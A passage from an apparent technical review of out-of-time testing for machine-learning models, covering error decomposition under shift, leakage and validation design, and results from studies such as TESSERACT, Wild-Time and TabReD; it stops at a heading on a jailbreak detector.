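Let $P$ be the earlier period and $Q$ the later one. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error on cases with input $x$ in each period. The method introduces a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. The change in average error is then the sum of three terms:

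$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{change in inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q] - E_S[R_P]}_{\text{change in relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{change in inputs}}$$

Suppose a model sorts customers' messages by topic. In the first year 80% of messages are typed and 20% dictated, and in the second year 20% are typed and 80% dictated. The model gets 10% of typed messages wrong in both years, but its error rate on dictated messages rises from 30% to 40%. The shared distribution here is half typed and half dictated.

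| Mix of messages | Error rates from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First year (80% typed) | First year | 14% |
| Shared (50% typed) | First year | 20% |
| Shared (50% typed) | Second year | 25% |
| Second year (20% typed) | Second year | 34% |

Of the 20-point rise, 15 points (6 + 9) come from the change in the mix of messages, and the other 5 come from the change in the relation.

With many inputs, nobody can list the mix by hand, so the researchers train a second classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which period a case came from. If the two periods supply equal numbers of cases, each earlier case is weighted by its estimated probability of being a later one, and each later case by its estimated probability of being an earlier one. Cases that clearly belong to one period therefore get little weight. The weighted average errors are in the two middle rows of the table.

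Cai and colleagues first tried this on shifts between places, using 2018 census data to predict whether people had jobs. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, and 2.1 to a change in the inputs. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change in the relation may therefore be a change in a variable that nobody recorded.

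Two other cases involved changing the ages in the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points of accuracy on the general population, nearly all from inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. Adding people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

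The test closest to a temporal shift used satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. The mix of world regions also changed. An ordinary model's performance dropped 7.4 points, essentially all because of a change in the features it extracted from the images. A network trained to make those features look alike in both sets reduced the drop from changed inputs to 1.7 points, but raised the drop from a changed relation between inputs and labels to 5.3, so it did no better overall.

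The method fails where the periods have no cases in common. If a hospital's new software renames every field, the second classifier can identify every record's period, and no shared inputs remain to compare. A malware family with no earlier counterpart causes a milder form of the problem. Its errors go into the last term, and the method can't show whether the relation changed. The method also compares only two periods at a time, needs known outcomes from the later one, and works only for error measures that are averages over cases, so it can't be used with F1.

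*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains two classifiers to tell the periods apart, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and outcomes. If the second does better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. On constructed test data, the method perfectly distinguished changes in this relation from changes in the inputs, but it gave a false alarm when the first classifier was too simple to learn how the inputs had changed. The method also measures how much the relation has changed, though a large change may not reduce performance much.

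### Model architecture and decay

The same shift can hurt some models more than others. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared neural networks on three tasks: identifying the sex of students in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, and assigning subject categories to papers on the preprint server arXiv. For each possible cut-off, they trained each network on all data up to that point and tested it on every later period.

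Some of the models were frozen pretrained encoders. These are networks that other developers had already trained on large general collections, and the researchers left them unchanged and trained only a small final layer. The portrait results, averaged over all cut-offs, include these four models:

| Model | In-period accuracy | Accuracy on later years | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 13.7 |
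| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 80% | 71% | 9.2 |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 66% | 58% | 7.9 |
| Smallest plain network | 69% | 62% | 7.1 |

Convolutional networks detect small local patterns anywhere in an image. This helps them pick out the details that best separate men from women in a given era, such as hair and clothing, but those details go out of date. The features that gave the best in-period accuracy therefore decayed fastest, while the frozen encoders started with lower accuracy but lost less of it. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that developers should consider how long a model will go without retraining as well as its in-period accuracy.

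The convolutional network was still well ahead on later years, and lost its lead only at very long horizons, where every model was close to guessing. The averages also combine very different results for different cut-off years. With a 1944 cut-off, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and the convolutional networks 16.7. With cut-offs of 1978 and 2012, most models did better on later portraits than on those from the cut-off year.

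The pattern was similar for reviews. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest in-period errors and the fastest decay. With the earliest cut-off, in 2014, a plain network that ignores word order predicted later ratings better than they did. On the papers, every type of trained network lost about three points of AUC, while DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder that had been the steadiest model on reviews, lost 6.5.

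Leakage may also explain part of the small decay on papers. Every text model the researchers trained takes its inputs from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so a classifier with a cut-off of 2000 benefits from text written long afterwards.

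## How to build a test on a later period

Sorting the cases by date is the easy part of an out-of-time test. Information from the test period can still reach the model through an outcome label, a tuning decision or a pretrained component. A lower score on later data can also have causes other than time.

### The procedure

Suppose a company has several years of dated files and wants to know how long a malware detector will keep working without retraining.

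1. Order the cases by date. The right date is the day on which the model would have scored the case. For a file, this is the day the company received it, which may be well before an analyst labelled it.
2. Choose a cut-off. Everything before it is available for training and model choice, and everything after it is for testing. The test period should last at least as long as the company plans to use the model without retraining.
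3. Leave a gap for outcomes that take time to become known. A case belongs in the training data only if the company could have known its outcome by the cut-off.
4. Divide the test period into windows, such as months, and score each one on its own. A running total over all windows so far would smooth out a sudden drop. Each window needs enough positive cases. With 100 malicious files, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points.
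5. Keep the real base rate in the test data.
6. Settle the preprocessing, the choice of model and the threshold before looking at any test result.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with several cut-offs.

Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus verdicts on a new app become stable after about a year, which is one reason they ended their data in December 2016. The delay also affects training, because a company that trained a detector on 1 January 2015 would have had only provisional verdicts on the newest apps. The researchers used verdicts collected later, so their out-of-time results may still be slightly too good.

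*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) deals with a longer delay, in models that predict who will use homelessness services in the next 12 months. A model built on 1 January 2019 can be trained only on outcomes up to that day, so the most recent complete 12-month period began on 1 January 2018. People who had used the services only before then would count as negatives in that period. The training data therefore also includes earlier 12-month periods, with start dates every three months back to January 2013. The test repeats this process for 18 cut-off dates.

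The sixth step is to apply the same rule to preprocessing as to training. Developers who choose input features by how well they separate the classes should use only training data to do so. Kan and colleagues did this in the extended version of the Android study, using 2014 apps to pick DREBIN's 10,000 most useful features.

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, applied the rule to software that looks for attacks in records of a computer's activity. They set each threshold at the highest score of any harmless case in the validation data. They also kept processes in the training data even if those processes later turned out to be part of an attack. Removing them would have required knowledge from the test period, which a company training the detector would not yet have had.

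Guerra and colleagues drew both their training and validation data from the period before the test, and used no data from the test period for either. Attacks were so rare that putting all the validation data after the training data would have left too few attacks for choosing a model, or would have thrown away useful records of normal activity.

Developers can get an in-period score for comparison from the same experiment by holding out some cases from the training period. Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30% of every time slice for this.

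### The three constraints in TESSERACT

Pendlebury and colleagues wrote the main conditions as formulas. Let $Tr$ be the training set, $Ts$ the test set and $time(s)$ the date of case $s$. The test period consists of windows of length $\Delta$, and window $k$ starts at $t_k$.

The first constraint, C1, requires all training cases to be older than all test cases:

$$time(s_i) < time(s_j) \quad \text{for all } s_i \in Tr,\ s_j \in Ts$$

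C2 requires the malicious and harmless cases in each test window to come from the same dates:

$$t_k \le time(s) < t_k + \Delta \quad \text{for every case } s \text{ in window } k$$

C3 requires the share of malware in the test data, $\delta$, to be close to the estimated share in real use, $\hat\sigma$:

$$\delta \simeq \hat\sigma$$

Pendlebury and colleagues were the first to propose C2 and C3. The extended version of their study gives F1 scores on apps from 2014 to 2018 for DREBIN and for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs.

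| Test setting | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| All three constraints met | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| C1 broken by ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| C2 broken | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| C3 broken, 90% malware in the test data only | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| C3 broken, 90% malware in training and test data | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Breaking C1 gives the model knowledge of the future, which raised DREBIN's score from 0.47 to 0.85 and DeepDrebin's from 0.36 to 0.84. Breaking C2 lets the model learn the date instead of the class. This raised DREBIN's score in the original study but lowered it here, from 0.47 to 0.30, probably because a clue about dates helps only if it indicates the same class in the test data as in training. Pendlebury and colleagues note that the test is not biased if the two classes have different dates only within the training data, although the model may still learn irrelevant clues.

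Breaking C3 raises precision but does not change sensitivity. The company's detector from the first section has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Its precision is 50% when 1% of files are malicious, and would be 92% if 10% were.

The true base rate can be hard to establish. Estimates for Android malware ranged from 6% to 18.8% of apps, and the researchers chose 10%, with 8% to 12% in any month. To reach such a target, they recommend randomly dropping cases from the larger class.

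C3 applies only to test data. Developers may change the share of malware in the training data if that helps. A larger share makes a detector flag more apps. The researchers tried different shares and compared them on a validation set that met all three constraints. A larger share does not always help. Training DREBIN on 90% malware lowered its F1 on a realistic test from 0.47 to 0.39.

### Which data to hold out for validation

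Developers also need validation data, for example to decide when to stop training a neural network. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that using the latest data before the cut-off for validation can lower performance, even though that data most resembles the test period. They compared 11 methods, including neural networks and decision trees, on TabReD, a benchmark of dated tables from industry.

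The test period always came after the cut-off, and only the split of the earlier data into training and validation sets varied. The table shows average changes from the usual split, which uses the oldest of that data for training and the newest for validation.

| Division of the data before the cut-off | Performance | Variation in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring dates | +2.17% | +154% |
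| Newest data for training, older data for validation | +2.18% | +17% |

Holding out the newest data for validation widens the gap between the training and test periods. When Cai and Ye moved the training data closer to the test period without changing the validation or test sets, performance rose by 1.62% on average. Validation cases that immediately follow the training cases are easier to predict than the test cases, so validating on them favours models that do well only over short horizons. Using validation data that is about as far from the training data as the test data is also improved performance, by 0.59%.

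Cai and Ye recommend training right up to the cut-off and validating on older data. Validating on data from before the training period instead of after it lowered performance by only 0.91%, less than the gain from fresher training data. The method assumes that the data change by a similar amount over equal intervals, and Cai and Ye found that it worked less well on datasets sampled unevenly over time.

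The result is consistent with out-of-time testing. Cai and Ye could show that a random validation split helped because they measured every model on a later period. Validation data is for choosing a model, and a score that estimates future performance poorly can still rank the candidates well. But a random split gives an in-period score, and a developer who reported it as expected future performance would repeat the mistake described in the previous sections.

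Random validation can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. On the icebreaker's fuel records, a random split would have led them to choose the random forest, with its R² of 0.99, over ridge regression, which did far better on later records. Judging by its results, Cai and Ye's benchmark doesn't contain near-identical records taken second by second, as the icebreaker's data does, so developers with closely related cases should be more cautious about random validation.

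Developers can avoid much of the trade-off by refitting, which means choosing the settings with a date-ordered validation set and then training the final model on the training and validation data together. *Time to Split* (2025), a comparison of tests for systems that recommend a user's next item, reports that a validation period matching the test period gave reliable model choices, and that refitting improved the final test results. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that there is still no standard procedure for dated tables, and reports results under both random validation and Cai and Ye's arrangement.

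### Controls for other causes

Performance can fall because the training set is smaller or the test period is unusually hard, as well as because of temporal shift. Researchers can check these possibilities by using training sets of equal size, adding a second cut-off, and training another model on data that includes the test period.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) combined two of these controls in *Mind the Gap*, a study of language models. They trained one model on documents up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, including documents from 2018 and 2019. They tested how well both predicted the words of the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, which were in neither training set. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

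| Collection | Control's training data from the test period | Perplexity, control model | Perplexity, older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The control also accounts for differences between the test months. Some months have longer documents, which raises perplexity for any model, so a rise between January and December would be weak evidence that the model had become outdated. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two models within each month and found that the older model fell further behind as the horizon grew. However, the control model could train on other articles about the same events as the test documents, so part of its lead may come from this overlap rather than from fresher knowledge of the language. The researchers had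 removed near-duplicate documents, which limits the overlap but does not rule it out.

A second cut-off can change the conclusion, as it did in a study of online advertising. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested models that predict whether a person will click on an advert. The data came from Avazu, an advertising company, and covered 40.4 million adverts shown over ten days in October 2014, about 17% of which received a click. Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, in three ways:

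- on 21–25 October, with tests on each of the next four days;
- on 22–26 October, again with tests on the next four days;
- on a random split of all ten days.

The table compares the AUC of the random split with the first test day after each cut-off.

| Model | Random split | After first cut-off | After second cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 |
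| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 |

With only the first cut-off, Liu would have concluded that the random split overstated AUC by about 0.014. At the second cut-off, the difference almost vanished. Training size may explain part of this, since the random split had 4.00 million training rows, the first cut-off 3.34 million and the second 3.95 million. But the nearest test day also changed from a Sunday to a Monday, so we can't tell from this comparison how much was due to size.

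The match at the second cut-off held only for the nearest days. On the last two test days, the random split's AUC was higher by 0.009 to 0.019. That gap doesn't measure decay alone, because some days were harder than others. Logistic regression was tested on 28 and 29 October after both cut-offs. Its AUCs on those days were 0.7497 and 0.7352 after the first cut-off, and 0.7517 and 0.7368 after the second. Moving the cut-off by a day changed the AUC by about 0.002, while moving from one test day to the next changed it by about 0.015. With a single cut-off, the lower AUC on the harder day would have looked like the effect of a longer horizon. Liu points out that the random split's test cases came from all ten days, and that testing every model on the same day would isolate the effect of the split.

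Advertisers need accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because they multiply the predicted chance of a click by the value of a click to decide how much to bid. Liu measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into 15 bins of equal width and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

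Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $n$ the total number, $\bar p_b$ the average predicted probability and $\bar y_b$ the share of adverts clicked. On the first test day after the first cut-off, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.0092, compared with 0.0051 on the random split. At the second cut-off, the random split again gave about half the later error, although the AUCs were equal. A random split can therefore give the wrong calibration error even when its AUC matches the later one.

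Liu trained every model three times with different random seeds, and for the neural networks this ratio changed from run to run. For DCN-v2 at the first cut-off, the random split's ECE was 74%, 104% and 58% of the later value in the three runs. Over both cut-offs, all test days and all models, the random split had the lower error in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the seed.

Calibration did not steadily worsen with the horizon either. For logistic regression after the first cut-off, the average ECE on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057. Four days is too short a test to rule out slower decay.

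Liu also tested recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities using recent outcomes. If a model's owner will recalibrate it, the test has to include that step, again using only data from before each test period. Fitting the correction to the previous six hours made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases. In the worst case, ECE rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112. The model had predicted too few clicks in the six hours before that day and too many on the day itself, so the correction raised probabilities that were already too high. On the test days where Liu could compare fitting periods fairly, using 12 hours of data instead of six reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 to 3–5 out of 36, but using 24 hours raised it again to 9–11. The best fitting period may be different for other logs.

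### Pretrained models that have already seen the test period

Many classifiers now use a language model that another developer trained on a large share of the internet. Even if every labelled training case predates the cut-off, the language model's training text may cover the test period. An out-of-time test of such a system has to start after the latest training cut-off of any of its parts.

Researchers often compare performance on cases from before and after a language model's training cut-off. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Frontier models need only one text*, a study of whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a text. Many of the study's 24 public text collections predate the models' cut-offs, so the models could have seen the texts in training. Accuracy on 200 stories from after the cut-offs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

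They also tested 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. The models agreed with a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, on 93–98% of these. They flagged as AI-written 0.5–5% of the articles that Pangram judged to be human, whereas the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a false-positive rate of 0.01% on older human texts. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the new articles, and AI models newer than the detectors may have written some of them.

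The accuracy on the 200 new stories is useful whatever caused the small difference, because the models could not have memorised those texts. The comparison is weaker evidence, and Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed why in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They tested five leading language models on questions about future events, scoring only those whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's cut-off. Memorised answers could not have helped, yet four of the five models did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model legitimately knows more about the months just before its cut-off, and this knowledge goes out of date.

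The argument can be put as an equation. Let $m$ be the model's measured average error on questions from before its cut-off, $m_0$ the error it would have had without memorised answers, and $L$ the reduction due to leakage:

$$m = m_0 - L$$

The researcher can measure only $m$. If errors range from 0 to 1 and $m$ is 0.15, then $m_0$ could be anything from 0.15 to 1 and $L$ anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions makes $m$ more precise but does not narrow these ranges. Equal scores before and after the cut-off do not rule out leakage, since a difference in difficulty can cancel its effect.

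Even a partial memory of the answer can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Zhang and Stadie measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given 40% to an event that did happen. Its error would be $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the error.

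They propose two ways to measure leakage. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the model's cut-off, on the assumption that real knowledge goes out of date gradually while memorised answers end abruptly. The other uses a similar model that could not have been trained on the answers, and subtracts its change in performance from the first model's change over the same dates. The second model has to be a good match. When the researchers used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, though a better-matched comparison had found no significant leakage.

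To check the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from the documents for one copy. With up to 64 training documents per question, the copy that saw the outcomes had a Brier error up to 0.063 lower than the other. The jump at the cut-off was 0.052 for the copy that saw the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The 0.052 jump overstated the true average benefit, which was 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the copy that saw them leaned towards "no" afterwards, which raised its error on later questions and enlarged the jump. A jump is therefore better evidence that leakage exists than of its size. Among released models, they found a significant jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off.

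Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a more direct check for finance in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with a cut-off of December 2023, only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They added the model's probabilities for "up" and "down" to measure how strongly it appeared to remember the day. For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. For days after the cut-off, the sum averaged almost zero.

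Gao and colleagues then checked whether forecasts from news headlines worked better where the model's recall was stronger. On days before the cut-off, a one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this effect was 0.067 percentage points larger, or about a third. In 2024, after the cut-off, recall made no significant difference. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it detects leakage but does not correct the score.

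Developers can also train language models on data that ends at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces 12 models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, each trained on about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words. For stock returns, models whose training data covered the outcome period gained an extra 26.4 basis points (0.264%) per standard deviation of the forecast signal. The models are small, at 1.3 billion parameters, so they are better for measuring this bias than for estimating what a leading model could do.

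A test can leak later information even when the training data is clean. Researchers who test on past events usually write the questions afterwards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Later news mentions the company less, so questions generated from that news rarely ask about its future, though a forecaster at the time could have faced many such questions. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which researchers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the evaluation. It also warns that web searches limited to earlier dates can return results that reflect later knowledge. One such search returned an article about how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

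### The case for cross-validation

A date split uses data less efficiently than cross-validation. The model under test never trains on cases after the cut-off and is never tested on cases before it. The result also depends on a single test period. Cross-validation tests on every case once and averages over many splits, which should make its estimate steadier.

*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes* (Schnaubelt, 2019) reviews time-series research that supports this view. Bergmeir and Benítez found in 2012 that cross-validation caused no practical problems and gave steadier error estimates than testing on the last block of data. In 2014 Bergmeir and colleagues recommended, for small samples, a version that holds out continuous blocks of time. In 2018 they proved that random cross-validation is valid for models that predict a series from its own past values, provided that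 the model includes all the past values that matter and the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The 2012 study also covered only stationary series.

Researchers can reduce leakage from neighbouring cases by leaving a gap of $h$ observations on each side of the test block, where $h$ is large enough to make the remaining training cases independent of the block. For the icebreaker's fuel records, this would have removed the near-identical neighbours. But the training data would still include records from after each test block, so the estimate would not reflect decay.

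The best way to estimate later performance can depend on whether the series changes over time. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compares several estimation methods on artificial stationary series and on 62 real series. Cross-validation was competitive on the stationary series. On the real series, repeatedly splitting the data at randomly chosen dates generally gave the most accurate estimates.

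Schnaubelt tested eight validation methods on artificial series that changed gradually at a speed he controlled. Cross-validation had the lowest errors on series that did not change. As the change grew stronger, its errors rose fastest, and methods that always train on the past and test on the future became better. He then repeated the comparison on daily prices for S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. Random cross-validation performed worst on these prices, and its disadvantage was around 10% of the estimated error.

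These studies concern forecasts of a series from its own past, so the results may not transfer directly to a malware detector. *Beyond IID* (2026) distinguishes forecasting, which predicts future values from past data, from most work with dated tables, where a model makes its predictions later, using inputs that arrive then. It argues that the two need different validation. Cross-validation is a problem for both, though, because its guarantee assumes that the data is not changing, and an out-of-time test is meant to find out whether it is.

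After the test, the company can retrain the final model on all its files, including those from the test period, so the test does not permanently reduce the training data. The company can also move the cut-off forward in steps. With 36 months of files, a first cut-off after month 12 and a new one each month, every file from months 13 to 36 serves as a test case, and most later serve as training cases too. This takes 24 training runs.

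Testing at several cut-offs still does not give independent results. Liu's two experiments each needed nine of the ten days of data, so they shared most of their days. A large test set does not show how much results vary between training runs. When Liu resampled the test cases, 43 of the 48 changes in calibration error after recalibration appeared larger than chance would explain, but 20 of those 43 were within the variation between runs with different random seeds. For models that vary this much, developers should also repeat the training at each cut-off.

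## How much performance falls in practice

Measured decay ranges from none to a 27-fold rise in errors. Some of this variation comes from real differences between tasks, and some from how researchers designed their tests.

### Wild-Time's six tasks

In 2022, Yao and colleagues trained a standard model for each of six tasks on data up to a cut-off year, then ran an in-period and an out-of-time test. The scores below are percentages, and the drops are in percentage points.

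| Task | Training years | Later years | In-period | Out-of-time | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in yearbook portraits (accuracy) | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images (accuracy) | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days (accuracy) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.0 |
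| Topic of HuffPost headlines (accuracy) | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 9.0 |
| Subject category of arXiv papers (accuracy) | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.8 |

(The paper describes the satellite split in more than one way. The years in the table match its image counts.)

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the six rows average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-period score. The average is 17.7 points, or 22%, when only the worst test period for each task is counted. The individual rows are safer to quote than any of these averages, which also mix accuracy with AUC.

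These results come from older models. The portrait model was a four-layer network, and the text models used DistilBERT, a small language model from before the current generation. Newer networks still perform worse on later data. In Holzinger and Colletti's 2026 comparison of architectures, a large convolutional network lost 13.7 points on yearbook portraits.

That figure is an average over all possible cut-offs, whereas Yao and colleagues used a single cut-off for each task. They tried every cut-off that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, and kept the one with the biggest difference between the two scores. They also included a dataset in the benchmark only if performance on it fell substantially. Wild-Time therefore shows how large decay can be, but not how common it is.

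Another problem with the row for deaths in hospital is that the model's inputs include the kind of diagnosis codes that Ramadan and colleagues found to leak the outcome. A doctor could never have used the model that scored 90.89, so the 18-point drop is weak evidence of how much a usable model's performance would fall on later data.

Results on later data also varied more from one training run to the next. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the mortality AUC was 0.6 points in-period and 9.0 points out-of-time. With so few runs, the out-of-time average has a standard error of about 5 points.

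### Outdated models and harder cases

To check whether the later cases were simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained a second model for each task on data from all years and tested it on the same later cases.

| Task | Trained up to the cut-off | Trained on all years | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 79.50 | 94.57 | 82% |
| Land use | 54.07 | 57.80 | 93% |
| Readmission | 61.33 | 57.18 | none |
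| Death in hospital | 72.89 | 91.00 | all |
| Headlines | 70.42 | 78.11 | 86% |
| arXiv papers | 45.94 | 52.12 | 79% |

(For portraits, the paper compares 94.57 with 81.98, which matches its score for a different training method. The table uses the standard model's 79.50.)

In five of the six tasks, most of the drop disappears, which suggests that the first model was out of date. However, the control favors the second model, which had more training data as well as newer data. In Lazaridou and colleagues' study, the control used the same amount of text for both models. Some test cases may also have been in the second model's training data, because the test set for a later year contains every case from that year and the paper does not mention removing those used for training.

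Readmission is the exception, because training on later patients lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, not much more than the variation between runs. A hospital that saw accuracy fall from 73% to 61% might have retrained its model every year without any gain. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which changed over time in all six tasks, so some of the fall may have little to do with the model's ability to distinguish patients with different outcomes.

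### Points, errors and years

The same result can look small or alarming depending on how researchers express it. Suppose a model's accuracy is $a_0$ in-period and $a_1$ on later data. The drop in points is $a_0 - a_1$, and the growth in errors is

$$\frac{1 - a_1}{1 - a_0}$$

The portrait model's accuracy fell by nearly five times as many percentage points as the land-use model's. The portrait model's error rate rose about tenfold, from 2.0% to 20.5%, while the land-use model's rose by about a tenth, from 41.9% to 45.9%. For AUC, the useful comparison is with guessing, which scores 50. The mortality model's AUC started 40.9 points above that level and fell by 18.0 points, losing 44% of its advantage over guessing.

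None of these figures measures how fast performance falls. The portrait model's 18.5-point loss is an average over 43 years of later photographs, and the mortality model lost almost as much within six years.

The gap between in-period and out-of-time accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues repeated the land-use experiment with 30% of each training year's images instead of 90%. In-period accuracy fell by 6.3 points and out-of-time accuracy by 3.4, so the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.1. Judged by the gap alone, the model trained on less data would look more stable, although it was worse on both tests.

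### The shape of the decline

Performance does not have to fall steadily as the horizon grows. In Wild-Time, the land-use model came closest to a steady fall, with lower accuracy the further the test year was from the training data. The two hospital models also did worse in the later of their two test periods, but two points are too few to tell a steady decline from a sudden fall or half of a cycle. There are only two periods because the public records give only a three-year range for each admission.

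The portrait model's accuracy fluctuated. It averaged 79.5% but fell to 63% in its worst year, and it was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986. Accuracy can therefore recover without retraining, and extrapolating a decline from the early 1980s into the next decade would have given too low an estimate.

Headlines show something closer to a step. The model did best on the earliest test year, 2016, and the published averages put a limit on how good that year can have been. Over the three test years accuracy averaged 70.42%, and the worst year was 68.71%. The best year can have been no higher than

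$$3 \times 70.42 - 2 \times 68.71 = 73.84$$

That is still 5.6 points below the in-period score of 79.40%. At least 5.6 points of the 9.0-point drop had therefore occurred by the first year after the cut-off, and the score fell relatively little afterwards.

A drop like this has two plausible explanations. News topics may change enough within a year to make an old model less accurate. Or the in-period score may be too high, because a random tenth of the headlines from each training year will include stories that other headlines in the training data also covered. Later headlines share far fewer stories with the training data. Testing on shorter windows would help to separate the two effects, since a loss caused by changing news should build up over the first months, while one caused by leakage should appear in full almost at once.

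Wild-Time is a poor guide to how often performance drops suddenly, because Yao and colleagues selected for gradual change. They excluded a dataset on how strongly candidate drugs bind to their targets because performance on it dropped abruptly in 2017, the first test year. The correlation between predicted and measured binding averaged 0.36 over the later years, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on all years.

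### When the split changes the winner

Decay matters for choosing between models if some lose more performance than others. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. They made three date splits by sliding a window along the data, then three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They trained four kinds of model on each split, with 15 random seeds.

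The ranking of the models changed with the type of split. XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on later data than on random splits, most clearly over a network that converts each number into a longer list of features. This happened in six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may be less robust to shift, or may do well on random splits by exploiting leakage through time. The second effect was extreme in the icebreaker's fuel records.

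Models that look up similar training cases also did better on random splits. Looking up old cases helps only while they resemble new ones. With random splits, one such model beat a plain neural network at predicting restaurant cooking times and insurance purchases. In the main date-split results, a model of this type was slightly behind the plain network on both tasks.

Scores also varied more between seeds on the date splits, especially for house prices, delivery times and shopping offers. The same was true of the mortality model in Wild-Time. Researchers who train a model once and test it on later data may therefore report a score that is unusually good or bad by chance.

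Unlike many comparisons, the experiment holds the amount of data constant, but the two types of split still use different test cases. A random test set covers the whole window, whereas a date-split test set covers only the end, which may be harder to predict. The changes in ranking are more convincing than the changes in score because, within each split, every model was tested on the same cases.

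TabReD's datasets also have a median of 261 input features, compared with 10 to 23 in the older collections Rubachev and colleagues reviewed. Some techniques that had improved results on an older benchmark, including long training on artificially altered copies of the data, mostly didn't help on TabReD. The researchers think temporal shift and the many noisy or overlapping features could both be responsible.

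They also give a reason why nobody knows how common decay is. They examined 100 datasets from existing benchmarks of this kind. Leaving aside those with leakage or other faults, 53 came from data collected over time and might contain drift, but only 15 of these had the dates needed for an out-of-time test. (In their review of earlier work, they repeat Wild-Time's 20% as the average drop.)

### A jailbreak detector over nine months

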